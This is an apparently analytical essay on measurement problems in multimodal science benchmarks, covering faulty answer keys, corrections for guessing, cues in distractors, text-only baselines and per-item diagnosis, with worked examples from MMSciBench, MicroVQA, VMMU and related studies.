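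Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. There is no sign that they favoured their employer, but any audit that uses models to find suspicious items is biased. It is good at finding wrong keys that lower models' scores and bad at finding wrong keys that match the models' own mistakes, so corrections tend to raise scores. Having experts review every item, as Zhai and colleagues did, reduces this bias.

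The exam has so many errors, despite being written by experts, partly because few people can check such specialised questions. The selection process probably contributed too, because the makers rejected questions that leading models of the time could already answer. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and models can solve 70% of the sound ones. The filter removes 665 sound questions and leaves 285. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones survive, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The filter alone therefore raises the error rate from 5% to about 15%.

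Choosing items because models fail them also raises the share with wrong keys. Cho and colleagues made a separate test from the 400 items that were hardest for open-source models, and sensibly checked every one by hand. Ye and colleagues examined 40 MMSciBench questions that every model had failed and sorted the wrong answers into five kinds of model error, with no category for a faulty key.

The makers of Humanity's Last Exam have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company runs it with open-ended answers, one attempt per question, no tools, and a model judge. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 68% (78% on reasoning and 58% on knowledge). GPT-6 Astra matches it on reasoning but scores 50% on knowledge. Artificial Analysis gives no error rate for the refined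 set, so it is unclear how much cleaner it is than the original exam. Scores on the two also can't be compared directly, because they use different selections of questions.

Error rates in ordinary multimodal benchmarks appear to be much lower. Cho and colleagues audited 32,688 items from their 19 source benchmarks. Two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each answered every item that survived an initial filter, compared their answers with the key and gave the item one of eight verdicts. A person settled disagreements. Cho and colleagues found label or scoring errors in 2.1% of the items, and a further 6.0% were ambiguous or unanswerable. The first figure may be somewhat low, since each item gets only one verdict and an item with a wrong key could be counted under another defect. Two human reviewers who labelled a sample of 1,000 items agreed with each other on 82.3% of them, so the verdicts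 involve a fair amount of judgement.

### How a 5% error rate affects the top scores

Take a multiple-choice benchmark of 1,000 items with four options each, where 50 items have the wrong option in the key. A model's score is

$$\text{score} = 0.95a + 0.05m$$

where $a$ is the share of sound items it answers correctly and $m$ is the share of faulty items on which it happens to pick the wrong option that the key calls right. A perfect model never does this, so it scores 95%. An imperfect model does so occasionally, and a model that has seen the key in training may do so often.

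| Model | Marks on 950 sound items | Marks on 50 faulty items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 950 | 0 | 95.0% |
| A: 98% accurate | 931 | 0 | 93.1% |
| B: 96% accurate | 912 | 1 | 91.3% |
| C: 96% accurate, has memorised half the faulty keys | 912 | 25 | 93.7% |

The gap between A and B shrinks only slightly, from 2 points to 1.8, but the scores understate how much better A is. A makes half as many mistakes as B, yet it is marked wrong 69 times to B's 87, only about a fifth fewer. Model C is no better than B at science but still scores higher than A. Any score above 95% would be suspicious, because a model can reach it only by matching some of the wrong answers in the key.

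None of this matters much for a weak model. A model that is 50% accurate would score about 48%, which would not change anyone's conclusions.

Reviewing only the items that a strong model is marked wrong on can therefore be an efficient way to find faulty keys. Of the 69 items that A is marked wrong on, 50 have a faulty key, so an expert who reviewed only those 69 would find every error. With a model that is 60% accurate, the expert would have to review more than 400 items to find nearly as many. Strong models have made this check far more practical than it was when MMSciBench came out. It still misses faulty keys that a model has memorised, like the 25 that C matches, so a builder should also have experts solve a random sample without seeing the key. The sample needs to be fairly large, because finding no errors in 100 random items rules out only error rates above about 3%.

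## Choosing an answer format and allowing for guesses

Benchmark builders must decide whether to show the model a set of answer options. Most science benchmarks do so for most of their questions, because marking then only requires comparing letters. However, a model can then earn marks by guessing, ruling out wrong options, or testing the options one at a time.

A model can easily solve MMSciBench's sine-graph item, whose curve is zero at $x = \pi/6$ and positive at $x = 0$, by testing the options at those two points. At $x = \pi/6$, option A, $\sin(x + \pi/3)$, equals 1 and the others equal 0, which rules out A. At $x = 0$, option D, $\cos(5\pi/6 - 2x)$, is negative, which leaves B and C, the correct pair. A model that tests the options this way doesn't have to work out the period or the phase used in the published solution.

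Without options, the item would test more but be harder to mark. A model might answer $\sin(2x + 2\pi/3)$, which equals option B, $\sin(\pi/3 - 2x)$, for every $x$ but looks different from both expressions in the key. The marker, now usually a model judge, would have to detect the equivalence.

A model can also use the options to detect a mistake. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that models typically begin a multiple-choice question as if it were open-ended. If their result isn't among the options, they try again or check each option in turn. This makes their responses longer, and running the multiple-choice version cost about as much as running the open-ended version and using a model to mark the answers.

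### Chance levels

The chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing, so it depends on how many different answers a model could give. With four options, it also depends on how many of them can be right:

| Rule for the item | Possible answers | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one option is right | 4 | 1/4 (25%) |
| Two or more options are right | 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 | 1/11 (9.1%) |
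| Any number of options is right, but at least one | $2^4 - 1 = 15$ | 1/15 (6.7%) |

The 11 answers are the six pairs of options, the four sets of three and the full set. For items where any number can be right, Ye and colleagues use 1/16 instead of 1/15, which counts choosing nothing as an answer. The difference is less than half a percentage point, even on a benchmark made up entirely of such items.

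Random guessing would score an average of 23.87% on MMSciBench's multiple-choice maths items and 20.01% on its physics items, more of which allow several right options. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, calculated exact chance levels for six sets of questions about videos and found a much wider range, from 12.8% on Video-MME v2 to 37.3% on QBench-Video, whose questions have two to four options. A score of 40% would be well above chance on Video-MME v2 but only 2.7 points above it on QBench-Video.

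### The correction for guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the items and guesses the rest, with chance level $c$. Its observed accuracy $a$ is then

$$a = k + (1 - k)c$$

and solving for $k$ gives the correction for guessing:

$$k = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

If a model can answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly and guesses at random on the other 40, it will get 10 of those right on average, for a score of 70%. The formula corrects this to 60%, since $(0.70 - 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60$. An exam that deducts a third of a mark for each wrong answer makes the same correction, because 70 right and 30 wrong answers earn $70 - 10 = 60$ marks.

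Ye and colleagues only subtracted the chance level. On MMSciBench's maths items, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 63.16% on multiple choice, or 39.29% after subtraction, compared with 47.29% on open-ended items. They suggested that the answer options in maths might mislead models.

But subtraction takes off too much, because it removes credit for guessing even on items the model knew. A perfect model would score 100% in both formats, yet its multiple-choice score after subtraction would be 76.13%, as if the options had misled it badly. Dividing by $1 - c$ fixes this:

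| Model (maths items) | Multiple-choice | Chance subtracted | Fully corrected | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.16% | 39.29% | 51.6% | 47.29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.03% | 24.16% | 31.7% | 21.71% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 46.58% | 22.71% | 29.8% | 19.19% |
| GPT-4o | 44.47% | 20.60% | 27.1% | 23.45% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 25.39% | 1.52% | 2.0% | 3.88% |

After subtraction alone, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama all score lower on multiple choice than on open-ended items. After the full correction, only Llama still does, and its multiple-choice score is so close to chance that the comparison means little. The full correction also changes the result for o1 on the maths items with pictures, where its multiple-choice score is 49.9% after subtraction alone and 63.7% after the full correction, compared with 61.93% on open-ended items.

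This removes the evidence that answer options mislead models, but it doesn't show that options help them. The two formats contain different questions, and the open-ended ones may be harder. Slightly more of them have pictures (38% against 34%), and some have several parts that must all be answered correctly. Gaps of about four points, like those for Gemini and GPT-4o, could easily come from these differences or from chance.

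Models also don't guess at random. One that can always rule out two of the four options, but has to guess between the others, will score about 50%. The formula corrects this to about 33%, even though the model can't fully work out any of the answers. The correction can also make a score too low when the wrong options, or distractors, match common mistakes. A model that works out 60% of the answers and makes one of these mistakes on every other question scores 60%, which the formula cuts to 47%, even though none of its correct answers were guesses. The corrected figure is therefore best read as a rough way to put formats on the same scale.

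Answer options seem to mislead models occasionally. On some topics in *STEER-ME* (2025), an economics benchmark, models did better with open-ended questions than when they reasoned first and then saw the options. The options may have been so similar that models matched a correct result to the wrong option.

### The same questions in both formats

Asking every question in both formats gives a fairer comparison. Piercy and colleagues did this with Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model from July 2026, on their six video benchmarks. Two model judges marked the open-ended answers, so the last column gives a range. The corrected figures come from applying the formula above to their scores.

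| Benchmark | Chance level | Multiple-choice | Corrected | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 86.7% | 83.4% | 54.0–63.2% |
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 80.6% | 75.8% | 22.6–30.2% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 84.1% | 78.8% | 56.0–63.8% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 74.7% | 59.6% | 60.3–64.2% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 82.6% | 74.6% | 64.5–65.6% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 68.2% | 63.5% | 38.0–43.6% |

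Random guessing explains the whole gap on QBench-Video. On the other five benchmarks, the corrected score is still at least nine points higher than the open-ended score, whichever judge marks the answers.

Strict marking explains part of the remaining gap between open-ended and multiple-choice scores. On EgoSchema, the judges gave the open-ended answers an average of 58 out of 100, but an answer needed 80 to count as correct. When a separate model matched each open-ended answer to the nearest option without seeing the video, 73.9% of the matches were right. The matched answers still scored below ordinary multiple choice on all six benchmarks, so seeing the options must help in some other way.

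Piercy and colleagues also tested three agents, systems that search a video in several steps before answering. They withheld the options until each agent had finished searching, then provided them for the final answer. Scores were within 3.4 points of those from ordinary multiple choice in all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark. The options therefore mostly helped the agents choose an answer and helped very little with the search for evidence.

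*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) found something similar in 27 language models on 15 text-only benchmarks. Multiple-choice scores predicted open-ended performance well when models did all their reasoning before seeing the options. When models could see the options while reasoning, those with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher than on the open-ended versions. Nearly every model still scored higher with the options after Raman and colleagues raised the open-ended scores to allow for guessing.

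Working out a slightly wrong answer and picking the closest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model got the multiple-choice version of a question right and the open-ended version wrong.

### How wrong options give the answer away

Distractors often differ from the right answer in ways that have nothing to do with the question. They may be vaguer, shorter or less plausible, or the right answer may be the odd one out. To measure how much these clues help, Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, without the question or the picture. On MMMU-Pro, where most items have ten options, it answered 51% of the items it hadn't trained on correctly.

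That result shows that the options contain more information than an ordinary model would normally use. On MMLU-Pro, a text-only exam set with ten options per question, the same model scored 41% after training and 23% with prompting alone, both well above the 10% expected by chance.

Cleaning up a benchmark may not help much. GoldenSwag is a subset of the commonsense test HellaSwag, selected to reduce such problems. The trained model scored 93% on GoldenSwag from the options alone, compared with 87% on the full HellaSwag.

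### MicroVQA's two rounds of rewriting

*MicroVQA*, by Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, is the best-documented attempt to remove these clues from a science benchmark with pictures. Twelve biologists wrote questions about microscope images, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. To answer the benchmark's 1,042 questions, a model must interpret an image, suggest a hypothesis or propose an experiment. The biologists' answers were detailed and often long, so the team used language models to turn them into multiple-choice items.

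A straightforward prompt produced poor items. GPT-4o scored 93% on them without the images, although most of the questions clearly required an image. Its written reasoning showed that it could rule out many distractors using general biology, or because they were vaguer than the carefully worded right answer.

The first round of rewriting made the items follow the conventions of medical exams. A physician-scientist trained in writing exam questions led the conversion of 50 items by hand, avoiding cues that help skilled test-takers guess the answer. The team then used software to tune a prompt until a language model's conversions resembled the handmade ones. This improved the items' form, but many were still easy to solve from their wording.

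For the second round, Burgess and colleagues built RefineBot, a system of language models. One model answers an item, explains its reasoning and lists the strategies it used. Another rewrites the question and distractors so that those strategies fail, and a third checks that the meaning hasn't changed. The cycle repeats until the answering model gets the item wrong, the check fails or the system reaches a set number of attempts. For example, one question about processes inside a virus had a distractor describing a process on the virus's surface, which a model could reject without looking at the image. The fix is to write distractors about processes that do occur inside a virus.

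| Model | After exam-style rewriting | After RefineBot | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.7% | 46.8% | 41.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 80.1% | 49.8% | 37.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2% | 51.7% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.1% | 51.1% | 35.4% |
| o1 | 81.6% | 52.8% | 35.3% |

Random guessing would score 22%. Biologists scored only 50.3%, partly because few of them know every branch of microscopy. Closer distractors make even a sound question harder, so the large drops in accuracy don't prove that the clues are gone. Running the models again without the images would test that more directly.

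RefineBot also biases comparisons between models. It used GPT-4o for every role and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an additional answering model. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro before the rewriting and more than four points lower afterward. Burgess and colleagues acknowledge a small bias against both of the models they used, although Claude's score fell no more than that of Pixtral Large, which had no part in the rewriting.

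Rewriting items until a model fails can raise the share of faulty items, as can selecting items that models fail. Here, a rewrite could add a distractor that happens to be true, so the biologists reviewed every item and corrected about 12%.

### More options, shuffled options and open answers

Going from four options to ten lowers the chance level from 25% to 10%, but the extra distractors can add new clues to the answer. MMLU-Pro's makers used GPT-4 Turbo to add options to questions from MMLU, an older four-option set. Chandak and colleagues trained a model to answer from the options alone, and it scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro. Corrected for guessing, those scores are 19% and 34%. Raman and colleagues prompted models without training them on the options and found that most did worse from the options alone on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, though still better than chance. More options probably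 make casual guessing harder but still leave patterns that a model can learn.

Raman and colleagues also tried a "none of the above" option, which replaced the right answer in a quarter of four-option questions. This made the options alone less informative and cut the reasoning models' lead over other models on the options-only test from 12.6 points to 5.3. As a side effect, reasoning models that weren't shown the question chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, apparently because they treated the prompt as a trick question.

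Shuffling the options prevents a model from scoring higher by favouring a position such as B. Neither shuffling the options nor replacing letters with digits moved Gemini 3.6 Flash's score by more than 1.3 points on any of the six video benchmarks. Smaller and older models can be much more sensitive to presentation. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models with 48 layouts that differed only in labels and punctuation, while controlling for the order of the options. On one dataset, changing the layout moved LLaVA-OneVision from second-last to first, a difference of nearly 50 points.

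One cause is how models split text into chunks called tokens. Some models merge an opening bracket and the letter A into a single token, so the bare letter they are supposed to output never appears in the prompt as a separate token. MMMU and MMMU-Pro both use bracketed letters. More recent models' scores vary less across layouts, but GPT-5.2-mini's score on one benchmark still ranged from 67.6% to 71.8%. Rosenthal and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders publish the exact layout they used.

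A stricter form of shuffling is to ask each question once for every rotation of its options and give credit only if all the answers are right. With four options, a random guesser succeeds once in 256 tries. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in PoVisLE, a benchmark of Polish language and culture, where the chance level on multiple-choice items is 0.38%. Kołos and colleagues had also revised items that models could often solve from the picture and options alone. Six leading model configurations still scored 40% to 56% without the question, compared with 45% to 66% with it. In many items only one option seems to fit the picture, which remains true however the options are ordered.

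Open-ended questions remove these clues. When Chandak and colleagues removed the options from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and used a model to grade the answers, accuracy fell by more than 20% and the best model scored 60%. Guessing would explain part of the fall, since a model that can answer 60% of the questions without options would score about 70% on four-option items by guessing on the rest. The ranking of models also changed. Rosenthal and colleagues found that multiple-choice and open-ended rankings agreed only weakly to moderately, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.09 to 0.67 on three datasets.

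Removing the answer options from an existing multiple-choice benchmark can make many of its questions unusable. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro questions they examined, often because the question was too vague without its options. The questions they kept came disproportionately from science and maths, where a question more often has a single answer.

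Many school science items should therefore convert well with a little rewording. MMSciBench's prism item could ask which of the nine numbered lines the light might follow, with "4, 5 and 6" as the correct answer. A guesser would then have to choose from 511 possible sets of lines instead of four options, and would no longer get a hint from option D.

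## Checking that the picture is needed

A question can come with a picture that isn't needed to answer it. In one MMSciBench question, the model has to find the work done by a force on a 5-kilogram object, the average power and the final power. The question has a picture, but the text gives the mass, the 10-newton force, the frictionless surface and the three seconds of pulling, so a model can find all three answers without the picture. The acceleration is 10/5 = 2 metres per second squared, so the object travels 9 metres and reaches 6 metres per second. The force does 10 × 9 = 90 joules of work, at an average power of 30 watts and a final power of 10 × 6 = 60 watts.

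The cannon question has a picture too. Its text gives the shell's path as an equation, in which $k$ depends on how the gunner aims:

$$y = kx - \tfrac{1}{20}(1+k^2)x^2$$

The shell lands where $y = 0$, at $x = 20k/(1+k^2)$, which is at most 10 kilometres. To hit an object 3.2 kilometres up at horizontal distance $a$, the gunner needs a $k$ that solves $a^2k^2 - 20ak + a^2 + 64 = 0$, which is possible only if $a$ is at most 6 kilometres. A student may find a sketch of the curve helpful but can do the algebra without it.

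The prism item is different because only its drawing shows which numbered line is which ray. It is image-dependent, meaning that a model can't answer it reliably without the picture. If a benchmark mixes the two kinds of item, a model may answer some of them from the text alone, and its score would then overstate how well it reads pictures.

### Running the items with parts removed

The basic check is to run the same items several times, each time leaving something out:

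| What the model receives | What a score well above chance suggests |
|---|---|
| Picture and text | This is the ordinary score, for comparison |
| Text only | The text settles some answers, or the model can work them out from what it knows |
| Picture only, with any options but no question | The picture fits one option better than the others |
| Options only | The wording of the options gives answers away |

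The text-only run matters most for a multimodal benchmark, and its accuracy is called the text-only baseline. The other two runs help explain a high baseline. If the options alone account for most of that accuracy, the builder should rewrite the distractors; otherwise, the questions probably contain too much information.

The result depends on whether the tester deletes the picture or replaces it with a blank one, and on whether the prompt tells the model to guess or to decline when it can't answer. For multiple-choice items, requiring an answer is better because a refusal counts as wrong and can pull the baseline below chance. If the benchmark presents each question as a screenshot, the tester first has to transcribe the text, because removing the picture would also remove the question.

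### What happens to scores without pictures

MMMU has a high text-only baseline. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, gave GPT-4o the 847 multiple-choice questions in MMMU's validation set without their pictures, and it answered 52.3% correctly. They limited it to ten tokens of output, which left no room for reasoning, and counted refusals as wrong, so it could probably answer more of the questions from the text alone. Text-only scores rise with the size of the language model inside a VLM. For one family of models, moving to a larger language model raised the score more than adding the pictures did. A baseline measured on an old model is therefore a poor guide to how well a new one can do without the pictures.

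Other benchmarks show much larger drops. *KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026) collects questions from Korean exams and competitions. Without the pictures, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 45.15% to 20.43% and GPT-5-mini's from 21.32% to 9.75%. The scores with pictures match those on a hard subset of 627 questions, so the comparison seems to cover only that subset.

The way Lee and colleagues chose these questions makes the drop hard to interpret. They started with 68,214 questions and discarded any that at least one of four multimodal models answered correctly, which left 3,466. The hard subset contains only those that three more models also got wrong. This filtering would have removed most questions with an obvious answer, whether the clue was in the text or the picture. That may be why GPT-5-mini scored below the roughly 20% that random guessing would probably get. We can infer little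 from the low baseline about the exams the questions came from.

Human judgement of whether a question needs its picture can't replace testing models without the picture. *VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,548 multiple-choice questions from Vietnamese school-leaving exams, driving tests and IQ tests. OpenAI's o3 first judged whether the text and options alone determine each answer, and people then checked its labels. This process classified 2,363 questions (92.74%) as needing the picture and 185 as not needing it. Yet five closed models averaged 51.47% accuracy without the pictures, compared with 72.74% with them and 25.92% expected by chance.

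All five models answered the same 497 questions correctly without the picture. Only 185 questions are labeled as answerable from the text, so at least 312 of the 497 supposedly need the picture. This can happen because the labels record whether the text proves the answer, while a model only has to find one option more plausible than the rest. Dang and colleagues classified the text-only responses of two models and attributed 63% of Claude Sonnet 4's and 78% of Gemini 3 Pro's to subject knowledge or eliminating options.

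Memorization seems to have played a small part. Gemini 3 Pro's responses included claims to recall 253 of the questions, but only 56 of these claims matched the original exam exactly, and the model answered little more than half of the 253 correctly. This count is a minimum, because a model can have memorized a question without any sign of this in its response.

Open-ended questions are harder to answer correctly by guessing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contains 522 open-ended tasks about photographs and videos, such as judging whether a car would fit between two parked ones. The tasks test everyday visual intuition and exclude specialist knowledge. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the photographs and videos and 6.6% without them. In the second condition, the prompt included an instruction not to guess, which may have lowered the score.

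GPT-6 Astra attempted every task three times without the media. It passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 all three times. Many of the passes were on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rowing boat had passed in front of or behind another boat. Its first answer, "behind", was correct, but it gave a different answer on the next two attempts.

A benchmark builder who wants to find the items a model can answer without the image should test each item more than once with the image removed. On 1,000 four-option items, random guessing gets about 250 right in one run but only about 16 right in every one of three runs. Repeating the test filters out lucky guesses only if the guesses are independent, so the builder should shuffle the options between runs.

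### Allowing for chance

A natural summary is the share of a model's accuracy that remains when the pictures are gone. The trouble is that guessing contributes to both scores. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract the chance level from each:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{full}} - c}$$

Here $a_{\text{blind}}$ is accuracy without the pictures, $a_{\text{full}}$ is accuracy with them, and $c$ is the chance level. Retention equals the ratio of the two scores after both are corrected for guessing. A retention of 0 means the model does no better than chance without the pictures, and 1 means removing them does not lower its accuracy.

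Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, was tested with and without pictures on BLINK, a set of visual perception questions, and on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams. After allowing for chance, the share of accuracy it retained without the pictures was 0.27 on BLINK and 0.66 on MathVerse, which suggests that pictures matter more on BLINK. The simple ratio of accuracy without pictures to accuracy with them does not show this difference, since it was 0.83 on BLINK and 0.85 on MathVerse.

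The reason is that the model was much closer to guessing on BLINK. The two pairs of ratios imply that its accuracy with pictures was about 1.3 times the chance level on BLINK and 1.8 times on MathVerse. The invented scores below produce the same ratios:

| | Chance level | With pictures | Without pictures | Simple ratio | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like BLINK | 40% | 52% | 43.2% | 0.83 | 3.2/12 = 0.27 |
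| Like MathVerse | 25% | 45% | 38.2% | 0.85 | 13.2/20 = 0.66 |

In the first row, most of the accuracy that remains without the pictures comes from guessing. With the pictures, the model scored only 12 points above chance, and removing them cut its score by nearly nine points.

The same calculation on VMMU gives an average retention of 0.55, compared with a simple ratio of 0.71. So the five models keep, on average, over half of their above-chance accuracy without the pictures, even though 93% of the benchmark's questions are labeled as needing them.

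Retention is unreliable when a model scores near chance even with the pictures, because the denominator is small. In the BLINK-like row, two extra points on the text-only run would raise retention from 0.27 to 0.43. Retention also depends on both the model and the benchmark. On the free-form questions in one training set, Gemma 3 kept about three-quarters of its accuracy without the pictures, while InternVL3-9B kept about half.

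### Training a model on the test's text

A text-only run shows what a model can already answer without the pictures, but a benchmark's text may also contain patterns that a model could learn. To look for them, Brown and colleagues deliberately train on the test set. They split the items into five parts, train a language model on the questions, options and answers of four parts, and test it on the fifth, all without pictures. They do this five times, testing on a different part each time, so that every item is tested but never on a model that trained on it. If training raises the score well above the model's original score, the text contains learnable patterns. The whole procedure took 14 minutes for MMMU on one modern chip.

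| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of rooms, and CV-Bench, which uses still images, both build their questions from templates, and some answers are much more common than others. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer 2. When CV-Bench asks which object is closer, the answer is books in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them.

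An ordinary text-only run can miss such patterns completely. Before training on the test's own text, the model scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, almost the same as on MMStar, which had already been filtered to remove questions that language models could answer without the images. Training then added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar. MMMU has the opposite problem. Its text-only baseline is high and training on its text adds little, so models seem to answer its questions from what they already know.

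Models can probably learn to answer science questions without the picture more easily when the questions are generated from templates than when they come from old exams. They can learn this without training on the test questions. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them.

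They also tried removing the predictable questions. Hand-written filters removed 54% of VSI-Bench's questions, which lowered the trained model's score from 44.7 to 32.0 with text only and from 57.1 to 48.7 with videos. The gap between the two scores widened from 12.4 points to 16.7, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4, so the filters did find the predictable questions. But they also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones.

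A model's score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the pictures it trained on. *Same Reward, Different Skills* describes training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems, which raised its accuracy on new problems with pictures by 23.8 points, from 17.5%. Training with a plain grey rectangle in place of every picture still raised accuracy on the same test by 12.5 points. For a larger version of the model, training with grey rectangles produced 78% of the gain from training with the real pictures. Much of the improvement in both models probably came from getting better at geometry or at giving answers in the right form, rather than from learning to read diagrams.

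### Diagnosing individual items

To repair a benchmark, its builder needs to know which items are at fault. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes SRCoD, a method that sorts items into four types. It calculates a score for each type from the probabilities that an average model answers the item correctly when given nothing ($p_0$), the picture alone ($p_v$), the text alone ($p_t$) or both ($p_{vt}$), and assigns the item to the type with the highest score. The last two columns of the table show the scores for two MMSciBench items, calculated from invented but plausible probabilities.

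| Type | Score | 5-kilogram object | Prisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: picture or text is enough | $\min(p_v, p_t) - p_0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Visual: the picture is enough | $p_v - \max(p_t, p_0)$ | −0.90 | −0.15 |
| Textual: the text is enough | $p_t - \max(p_v, p_0)$ | **0.90** | 0.15 |
| Synergistic: the model needs both | $p_{vt} - \max(p_v, p_t)$ | 0 | **0.50** |

For the 5-kilogram object, the assumed probability of a correct answer is 0 without the text and 0.90 with it, whether or not the picture is included. For the prisms, it is 0.25 without the text, 0.40 with the text alone (because option D gives a hint), and 0.90 with both the text and the picture.

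A builder could estimate these probabilities by counting right answers from a few models, but the result would depend heavily on which models took part. If none of them can read graphs, the graph will seem to make no difference even on an item that needs it. To reduce this problem, SRCoD fits a statistical model that separates the abilities of the tested models from the properties of the items. It also starts from a separate estimate of how much information about the answer the picture and the text each contain, and gives this estimate more weight when it clearly favors one type.

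To check the results, people labelled 1,000 items from each of ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench (a general set of picture questions) by what would be enough to answer them: the picture alone, the text alone, either one, or only the two together. SRCoD matched these labels better than the six alternatives, which included comparing raw accuracies. The VMMU results are a reason for some caution about this check, because people's judgements of what a question needs can differ a lot from how models answer it.

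Items with several pictures require another check, because one picture may be enough to answer them. Cho and colleagues found that 21.2% of the items in their audit can be answered from a single picture and another 3.0% from the question alone. That last share was higher in MV-MATH, a set of maths problems with several pictures each, at 16.1%. They also tested models with all but one picture hidden and calculated how much of the benefit of having all the pictures remained. The median over 23 open models was 78% on the items that the audit removed and 18% on those it kept.

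### MMSciBench's gap between text and picture items

Ye and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 36.28 points lower on MMSciBench's picture items than on its text-only items, and they take this as evidence that the model has trouble combining pictures with text. But the two sets contain different questions, so the gap also reflects any other differences between them.

Subject is not the explanation. The published totals are detailed enough to work out the scores for each subject:

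| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Text-only items | Picture items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 69.6% | 33.7% | 35.9 points |
| Physics | 74.4% | 39.0% | 35.4 points |
| Both | 73.2% | 36.9% | 36.3 points |

Answer format explains some of the gap between text-only and picture items. Open-ended questions make up 39% of the picture items and 17% of the text-only ones, and Gemini scored 46.50% on open-ended items overall, compared with 68.82% on multiple choice. If only format mattered, Gemini would score 65.1% on the text-only items and 60.1% on the picture items. Format therefore accounts for 5 points of the gap and leaves about 31 unexplained.

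Poor vision may well account for much of the rest, but the data can't show how much. Questions with pictures cover different topics from those without, such as solid geometry and circuits, and may need longer chains of reasoning. The difficulty labels can't be used to check this because nearly all the items have the same rating. The picture group also includes items like the cannon question, where a wrong answer comes from a mistake in algebra.

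Running the 1,167 picture items without their pictures would be a far better test and would take little compute. Random guessing would score about 13% on them, assuming they have the same chance levels as other items in their subject. If Gemini also scored 13%, all of its above-chance accuracy on these items would depend on the pictures. If it scored 30%, its retention would be 0.71, and most of the items would not be testing vision. The run would show whether the pictures help, but not how many of the wrong answers come from errors of perception.

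### One question in several forms

A benchmark can avoid the different-questions problem by presenting the same question in more than one form. MathVerse rewrites each problem in several versions that move information from the text into the diagram. In one version the text describes the whole figure, and in another the question is part of the image. If a model solves the first version but fails the second, the mathematics can't be the reason it failed. This design may also explain MathVerse's high retention, since some versions repeat in words what the diagram shows.

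*MME-SCI* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents each of 1,019 questions from Chinese high-school science and maths in two ways, as typed text with a separate picture if the question has one, and as a single screenshot. VMMU has a similar pair of conditions.

| Benchmark | Model | Typed text, separate picture | Single image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME-SCI | Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 38.86% | 41.32% |
| MME-SCI | o4-mini | 37.00% | 35.62% |
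| MME-SCI | Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.75% | 18.47% |
| MME-SCI | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.08% | 19.43% |
| VMMU | Gemini 3 Pro | 87.92% | 86.33% |
| VMMU | o3 | 76.59% | 73.98% |
| VMMU | Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.44% | 50.58% |
| VMMU | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.30% | 51.75% |

Claude Sonnet 4 scores 5 points lower on one benchmark and 14 points lower on the other when the text is part of the image, while Doubao-Seed-1.6 does slightly better with screenshots. Because the questions are the same, these differences must come from presentation, apart from random variation between runs. A score from a screenshot benchmark such as mmJEE-Eval therefore partly measures how well a model reads printed text.

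Both forms include the figure, so neither shows whether it is needed. MME-SCI also has a text-only mode, but it appears to contain only the 214 questions that never had a figure. Comparing scores on those questions with scores on the other 805 would have the same problem as the MMSciBench gap.

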